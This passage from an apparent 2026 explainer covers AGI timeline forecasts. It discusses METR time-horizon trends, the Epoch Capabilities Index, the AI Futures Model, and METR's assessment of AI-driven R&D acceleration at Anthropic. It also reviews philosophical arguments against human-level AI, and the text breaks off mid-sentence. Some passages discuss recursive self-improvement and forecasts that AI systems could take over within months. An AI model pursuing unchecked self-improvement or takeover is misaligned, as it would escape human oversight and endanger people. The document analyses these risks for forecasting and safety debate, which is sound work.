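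METR would expect part of the gap, because specialists working on their own projects are much faster than contractors. Naam accepts this but says people expected a factor of at most ten. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay the trend by five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

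The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation from some of OpenAI's figures, as given in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The calculation places each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range and draws METR's type of curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
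| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The 80% figures are less certain because they concern tasks much shorter than those in the data. Even so, Naam's claim that progress is much slower in real work seems to depend heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

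OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate progress. Success also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues, by contrast, that progress is clearly accelerating once one counts the models that companies have built but not released. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* responds to METR's November report on Anthropic, not to Naam. Naam replies to this kind of argument that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems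 to explain much of the acceleration.

Mowshowitz relies on test scores and Naam on work that researchers delegated, so both may be right about their own evidence. Naam's figures are more relevant to whether AI can replace the researchers, although they cover only a few months at two companies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index jointly estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models from the models' results. Results from models that have taken both an old test and a newer one put the two tests on the same scale, so the trend can continue after the old test becomes too easy.

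Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. On its internal version of the index, OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year from August 2025. According to Naam, each five-point gain has corresponded to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch's estimated pace and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

The agreement with METR is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because the conversion comes from METR's own data and both measures rely on tests with clear right answers. The index is better suited to showing whether progress is speeding up. METR used Anthropic's version in its November report and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also acknowledged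 that easily checked tests may exaggerate real improvement and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The index can't show how far away human-level AI is. Its points have no meaning outside the index, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and no score on it corresponds to the ability of an average office worker or a competent scientist.

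Converting points into hours would address this problem if the conversion could be checked for long tasks. Todd has used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but METR has almost no tasks that long to check the estimate against. Naam's argument has the same weakness, because the METR horizons he compares with the companies' data also come from ECI scores. If the conversion overstates the newest models' horizons, it accounts for part of the gap he found.

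### Two readings of a saturated benchmark

Models now master new benchmarks very quickly, including FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. METR called its enlarged task set nearly saturated after only weeks. People who think human-level AI is near count this as progress. Kwa and colleagues point out that test designers often select problems that current models fail. A model that solves them has therefore gained an ability its predecessors lacked.

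Critics conclude that the tests were poor. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were useless for most tasks. Test designers also prefer problems that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, works best on such problems, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A company can therefore improve its models faster on the kinds of tasks being tested than on work in general.

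If the gains are general, models should also improve on work that nobody can mark automatically, but if the gains come mostly from the kind of problem, performance on that work should lag behind. There is evidence for both explanations so far. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on researchers' tasks of two to four hours, while METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's use of such tasks.

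### How far to extend the line

The best argument for extrapolating is that people who expected the trend to slow have often been wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, describes forecasts for software engineering in 2026 that looked much too conservative a month after she made them. METR also found that an exponential curve fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

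The measurements so far can't be used to tell whether or when the growth will end. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it begins to level off. METR doesn't fit such a curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. Kwa and colleagues expect some causes to speed up the growth, such as AI taking over AI research, and others to slow it, such as limits on how fast computing power can grow.

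Even if the growth continues, the predicted date for human-level AI depends on what length of task counts as human level. Kwa and colleagues remark that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never reach. They chose a month, and say their forecast is about month-long software tasks rather than AGI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's line to a working year of 2,000 hours, and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation rather than a forecast of when products will be replaced. Requiring a year-long horizon instead of a month-long one adds 3.6 doublings, which take 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one.

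## Models that turn progress into dates

Some forecasters go beyond trend lines and build causal models, which calculate a date from the factors that drive progress. These forecasters have to assume, for example, how much computing power human-level AI needs, how quickly that power is becoming affordable, and how much AI systems speed up research. Critics can dispute each assumption, but in a complicated model it can be hard to tell which one determines the date.

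### A date from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, using biology to make the estimate less arbitrary.

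Ajeya Cotra took 10¹⁵ operations per second as a central estimate for the human brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning up to that age takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training a brain-sized neural network with the methods of the day. She then projected hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' willingness to spend to estimate when someone could afford each amount of computing. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

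Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with the brain in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to what an unknown algorithm will need. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

The numbers largely support him. If affordable computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two years, the gap between Cotra's two extremes amounts to 34 years. The date therefore depends mostly on how she weighted the possibilities in between. Even the low extreme needed a correction that can't be derived from biology, because machines may learn less efficiently than people do. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4's training took about twenty times the 10²⁴ operations of a human upbringing.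 But Cotra's other inputs, such as prices and spending, don't depend on the brain, and they were kept in later models.

### The first AI 2027 model

In April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system able to do an AI company's programming faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. One of its two methods measured progress by METR's time horizon instead of by comparison with the brain. It extended the trend in that horizon to the length of task such a system would need to manage, then adjusted for the difference between test problems and real work. The project ran the calculation many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

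Some of these runs assumed that the horizon would keep doubling at a constant rate, while others assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the usual argument for the faster curve. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should need few new skills to work for several months.

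In June 2025 a forum writer called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which attacked this curve in particular. Titotal argued that the project had not adequately justified the curve's shape, that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that it largely predetermined the forecast.

The last complaint is a matter of arithmetic. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for endlessly many doublings is:

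4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in about 22 months, and an AI with a one-second horizon would get there in about 35. Making the starting horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the result by only 13 months, compared with almost four years if the doubling time were constant. The horizon METR measured thus has little effect on the forecast in these runs.

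Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, accepted that titotal had found errors and corrected some of them, but he defended the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. A constant doubling rate never produces an infinite horizon, yet people can work on projects of almost any length, so he thought the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point for a machine to become as capable as a person. This is a good reason to consider faster-than-exponential growth, but it doesn't support the figure of 10%.

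Titotal examined the model as a volunteer. Sarma and colleagues want such checks to become routine for influential AI forecasting models, as they are in climate modelling. They also want the institutions that forecast AI to be independent of the companies whose progress they forecast.

### The current model, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of December 2025, combined the project's separate models of when AI would automate coding and what would happen afterwards into one model with three stages.

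The first ends with the automated coder, which the project defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model links the time horizon to "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would need, converts it into effective compute, and projects when a company will have that much. The projection includes some speedup from AI itself, because better coding tools let researchers improve algorithms sooner.

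With an automated coder, people still have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The project calls this skill research taste, and the second stage estimates how quickly AI acquires it. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can take over AI research entirely.

In the third stage, AI systems that do AI research build better successors. The model calculates whether they improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If they do, a "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), able to automate all white-collar work, may arrive soon after the SAR, followed by superintelligence.

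The milestones matter because people often compare the project's dates without noticing that they refer to different events:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the earlier model |
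| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | By 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the *AI 2027* project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the project kept its title even after his median forecast moved, because he still thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion. Others on the team expected it later, in some cases in the early 2030s.

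The December 2025 delay came largely from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. During 2026 the project moved its dates earlier again. The November figures come from The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), which reports that the latest update alone moved the forecast five months earlier. The project's largest piece of new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic that concerned the same research speedup the project had lowered its estimate of a year before.

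TED-AI is fairly close to the AGI that the LEAP panel considered in the spring, since both must outdo skilled people at desk work. The panel's median expert gave a 20% chance of such AI by 2039, while the project gives at least 35% before 2028. Differences in definition can't explain a gap that large. Most of it probably comes from the third stage, because a forecaster who doesn't expect AI to speed up its own development has little reason to expect the last steps to come quickly.

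### How strong the loop has to be

AI can help with AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Better AI tools speed researchers up, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is larger.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times A doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling A also doubles the amount of research AI can do. Then:

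growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is exactly 1, A grows at a steady rate. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, which is close to the curve titotal criticized. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so growth gradually slows. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden treated values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

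This calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers don't bring any chips with them, and many would spend their time waiting for results. Suppose that multiplying the number of researchers by L, with the same chips, multiplies useful research by only L^a, where a lies between 0 and 1. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − 1/r), and the loop accelerates on its own only if:

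a × r > 1

If r is 1.2, a has to be above 0.83. If a is 0.5, r has to be above 2. So two people can agree that AI makes researchers much faster and still disagree about whether an explosion would follow, because one of them thinks experiments are the main constraint.

Companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so progress can speed up for a while even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. An observed acceleration is therefore much weaker evidence for a strong loop than it appears to be.

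### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most public evidence about the loop came from the companies. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample, and its questions were too coarse.

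Four METR researchers studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. Their combined work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around fifteen staff members and examined data on training, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

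The resulting assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is mainly a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

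Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for why this last figure is lower. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the acceleration is the company catching up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

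METR then had to work out what caused the acceleration. Anthropic was increasing the computing power it used for training, but it had been doing so in the earlier period too. Training compute could explain a faster pace only if its own growth had sped up, and METR, which saw the figures, was confident that this was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because the pace changed around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, with other causes more important at the start.

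The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which he argues brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that it could publish, not its main evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

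Shlegeris's reply is correct but hard to evaluate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that details of what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement on the two most important points, what is causing the acceleration and whether it will continue. METR's own team disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

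The Indian Express reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment with tools far weaker than today's, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when they had been 19% slower.

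The gap between a twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in pace also affects the estimate of the loop's strength. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, the pace would have been about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI and 2 times with it, a ratio of 1.7. If the twelvefold gain were real, a would be only about 0.2, and the loop could sustain itself only with r near 5. If the real gain were twofold, a would be about 0.7, and an r of 1.4 would be enough. This estimate is crude, partly because it ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Still, if staff reported larger gains while the measured pace stayed the same, that would be evidence for a weaker loop.

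METR looked for limits on algorithms, data and computing power for training and experiments, and found none likely to stop further progress within twelve months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Staff also said that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, with only early signs of AI making important contributions alone. So METR observed a loop in which people still do an essential part of the work. The third stage of the AI Futures model describes what happens without them, which nobody has observed yet.

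Even the current figure had consequences for Anthropic, which had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year. In August the company said it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic has since stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

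### Changed minds

Several well-known forecasters changed their views within two weeks of the report. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within a year.

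Paul Christiano's change is the most striking because he was known for arguing that AI would transform the world gradually. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause until safety and security are much better. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

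The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was a prominent doubter in 2025. He thought that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back, and gave even odds that AI would learn as easily as a human worker by 2032. He now expects superintelligence, a harder milestone, by 2030.

These changes of mind are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most came in response to the same report, whose best evidence only METR and Anthropic have seen. The group is also small. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions that Christiano is married to Cotra, who now works at METR. Cotra says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also that the debate most needs far more and better concrete evidence. Mother Jones adds that even most people who worry about AI takeover still expect the extreme risks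 to be a few years away.

Mowshowitz also expects very fast progress but changed his view little, since he thinks the companies' earlier statements should already have persuaded people. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date a lot.

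Ramez Naam was not persuaded, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the success rates of agents inside OpenAI and Google contradict influential forecasts that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. His argument uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, while METR studied only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research, or if test scores are rising much faster than ability at ordinary research. METR's measurements don't exclude the second possibility, although METR notes that the index has sometimes understated practical gains.

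### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil set out the best-developed argument for later dates in April 2025. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and an interview with Patel that month, he estimated that AI would be able to fully replace remote workers around 2045. Erdil worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

He doubts the feedback loop for the reason represented by *a* in the formula above. He argues that ideas in AI have come from running experiments on ever more hardware, and that nobody knows how far thinking alone could replace those experiments. Past data can't settle this, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together.

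He also counts the major new abilities that scaling has produced. Since 2012, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown by nine or ten powers of ten, which in his view produced only a handful, such as fluent language and formal reasoning. An AI remote worker would need several more, including staying coherent over long projects and using common sense in unfamiliar situations. Companies can add perhaps three or four more powers of ten before limits on money and electricity slow them down. If each new ability takes as much scaling as earlier ones did, that isn't enough for all of them to arrive by 2030.

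Some of the abilities on his list have come faster than this reasoning suggests. Eighteen months later, models can work for hours on software and learn unfamiliar games, though they still do badly at tasks that need judgement. The count also depends on how the forecaster divides abilities. Someone who treats "reasoning" as five abilities instead of one gets a much faster rate.

His point about experiments has held up better. METR found no shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against his point, but only for the next twelve months and at one company that was buying more chips throughout. Testing the loop on its own would require a period in which AI labour grew quickly and computing power did not, and no leading company has had one yet.

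## Arguments that current methods, or any machine, will fall short

Erdil thinks machines will replace remote workers, but later than company leaders expect. Other critics go further. Some argue that no machine can ever match people, others that training a program on data can't produce human-level intelligence, and others only that today's language models won't get there. A flaw in one kind of program is weak evidence against programs nobody has written yet, but people often cite evidence against language models as if it counted against every machine.

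### Dreyfus and skill without rules

Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in 1965 and spent decades developing his reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he held that human expertise depends mainly on informal, unconscious processes and not on manipulating symbols. An experienced driver slows down before a bend without consulting a rule, and usually can't state one. Any rule written for her will have exceptions, and recognizing when one applies takes more unstated know-how. AI programs in the 1960s followed explicit rules, so Dreyfus concluded that they would never get far beyond tasks simple enough to spell out.

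Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He found three separate claims in Dreyfus's work: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs could already do.

Dreyfus argued that computers are limited because they have only finitely many states, while a person can respond to an indefinite number of situations. Papert answered that "indefinite" is too vague to test, and that once someone makes it precise, the claim either no longer seems true or describes a limit that people also have.

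Papert also accused him of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. Dreyfus wrote, for example, as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program that halves it at each step can find one entry among a million in about 20 steps. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all computers from the small machines of the day, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. And what chess feels like to a player, Papert added, doesn't tell anyone how a machine has to play it. (Dreyfus had by then lost a game to one.)

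Papert's logic was stronger than his assessment of his own field. He insisted that the field was not stagnating, but five years later Lighthill found a great deal of stagnation.

Hubert Dreyfus's account of skill has held up better than his conclusion about computers. Engineers can train a neural network to recognise faces without being able to state the rules for doing so, because the network adjusts its internal settings until its answers are mostly right. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated networks as a serious alternative to the older programme of writing rules, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had a similar body. In *Embedded or embodied?*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments but questioned whether the missing requirement was a body or a place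 in society. This is a new argument about what experience a learner needs, and it doesn't follow from the fact that skill is hard to put into words.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He is following a program, as a computer does, without understanding a word of Chinese, so he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

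The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Philosophers disagree about whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right, but the claim about human-level AI doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what machines can do. Searle grants that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also didn't deny that a machine could think. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes his remark that our bodies and brains are machines.

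### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), a software entrepreneur and a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible. In their view, human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and the only way to engineer it is to emulate that system in software. They hold that this requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and that nobody can build such a model. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as the book, called this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI.

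Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features a system must have to count as "complex" in the book's technical sense. The parts of such a system change over time and play different roles, several physical forces act on them at once, a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences at the start can become large ones later. The remaining feature, non-ergodicity, is central to the latest version of the argument, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

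A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6:

average over all players: (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

typical growth for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about 130 times the original stake, but a typical player has only about 0.5% of the stake left. A few extremely lucky players raise the average.

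A machine learning program that makes few errors in training is guaranteed to make few errors later only if the later data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't cover, so success in training doesn't guarantee success later.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee fails, but a program can do well without one, as people do. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model, since a few lines of code reproduce Peters's gamble perfectly. They accept that real complex systems are much less regular than the gamble, so their argument has to depend mostly on the other features.

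Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith survey existing mathematics and find nothing that fully models complex systems, which shows only that nobody knows how to do it now. To show that nobody ever could, they would need something like Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. They appeal instead to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model of anything. Human drivers crash, so a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than they do.

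Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same kind. Meteorologists can simulate realistic hurricanes, even though nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land. Uploading a particular person's mind might require an exact copy, but AGI requires only something with human-level intelligence. He also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument assumes. They prepare for hurricanes using rough computer models. Machines can use those models too if they are good enough for coping, and if they aren't, people can't cope either.

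Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the 2026 essay arguing against a different view, that physics already shows AGI is possible. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, and a brain is such a system. They reply that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reply to that view, but AI companies aren't trying to simulate a brain particle by particle. The reply also comes close to conceding Rapaport's point, because Landgrebe and Smith now write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models.

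Landgrebe and Smith claim, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. Chatbots have tested this claim. ChatGPT came out the same year as the book, and GPT-4.5 has since passed a Turing test, though only in short conversations, which are easier to get right than long ones.

Landgrebe and Smith haven't changed their conclusion. They predict that tests built from secret, continually renewed data will show that machines can't cope with material absent from their training. But Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3's secret games. They could fairly answer that a video game with fixed rules is nothing like a changing society, but they would then have to name a test that resembles one.

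### A proof about learning from data

Some cognitive scientists accept that a program could in principle think like a person, but deny that anyone could find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a mathematical theorem.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves slightly more like a person than random choice would:

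chance of a human-like behaviour ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description in bits. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat 5% by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as the descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia may also fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

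To prove that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could do it quickly could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the solver receives examples that each pair a string of n bits with one further bit, and must say which of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is promised that one of the two holds. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

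Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Then the solver could use it like this:

1. Treat each string as a "situation" and the further bit as the "behaviour".
2. Run the learning method on the examples many times.
3. Test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance, and if none exists, no run will. The solver would then have a fast method for an NP-hard problem, so if no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, Ingenia's method can't exist either.

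Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They also rule out building a mind in pieces, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

The proof has a gap where the solver treats arbitrary strings as situations and behaviours. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, while the proof requires it to work on any data that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour has many regularities, such as chess players making legal moves. A method could exploit these regularities and still fail on the data in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction.

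Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although researchers did so in 2012. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so "behaviour" could just as well mean "label". The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Repairing the argument would be difficult. Someone would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, then show that no learning method has built-in tendencies that suit that behaviour. Some networks learn to recognise images easily because their design fits the structure of images, and a design that fits human behaviour may also exist. A defender could point to behaviour that is unlearnable, such as a person encrypting messages with a secret key, but being unable to guess the key doesn't make a machine less intelligent.

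Guerzhoy's objection defeats the theorem as a claim about human-level AI, leaving only the well-known fact that no learning method works quickly on every kind of data. The Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) described the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learning methods make assumptions, and nobody has proved that suitable ones can't exist.

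Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against the word "inevitable". Anyone who says that AGI is bound to come needs a reason to think a workable way of building it exists, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved this. But a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 isn't calling it inevitable. Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that behave like people. Chess programs became stronger than any person without playing like one, and employers mostly want the work done well, however the machine does it.

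### LeCun on world models and planning

Most critics inside the field question current methods without making claims about all machines or all learning. About three-quarters of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted only that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. LeCun has given the best-known reasons for that doubt.

Yann LeCun thinks that planning means predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best, and that a model trained only to continue text has no way to make those predictions. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions like this correctly.

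LeCun also has a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has a chance e of going wrong with each piece of text it produces, and can never recover. The chance that an answer of n pieces is right is then:

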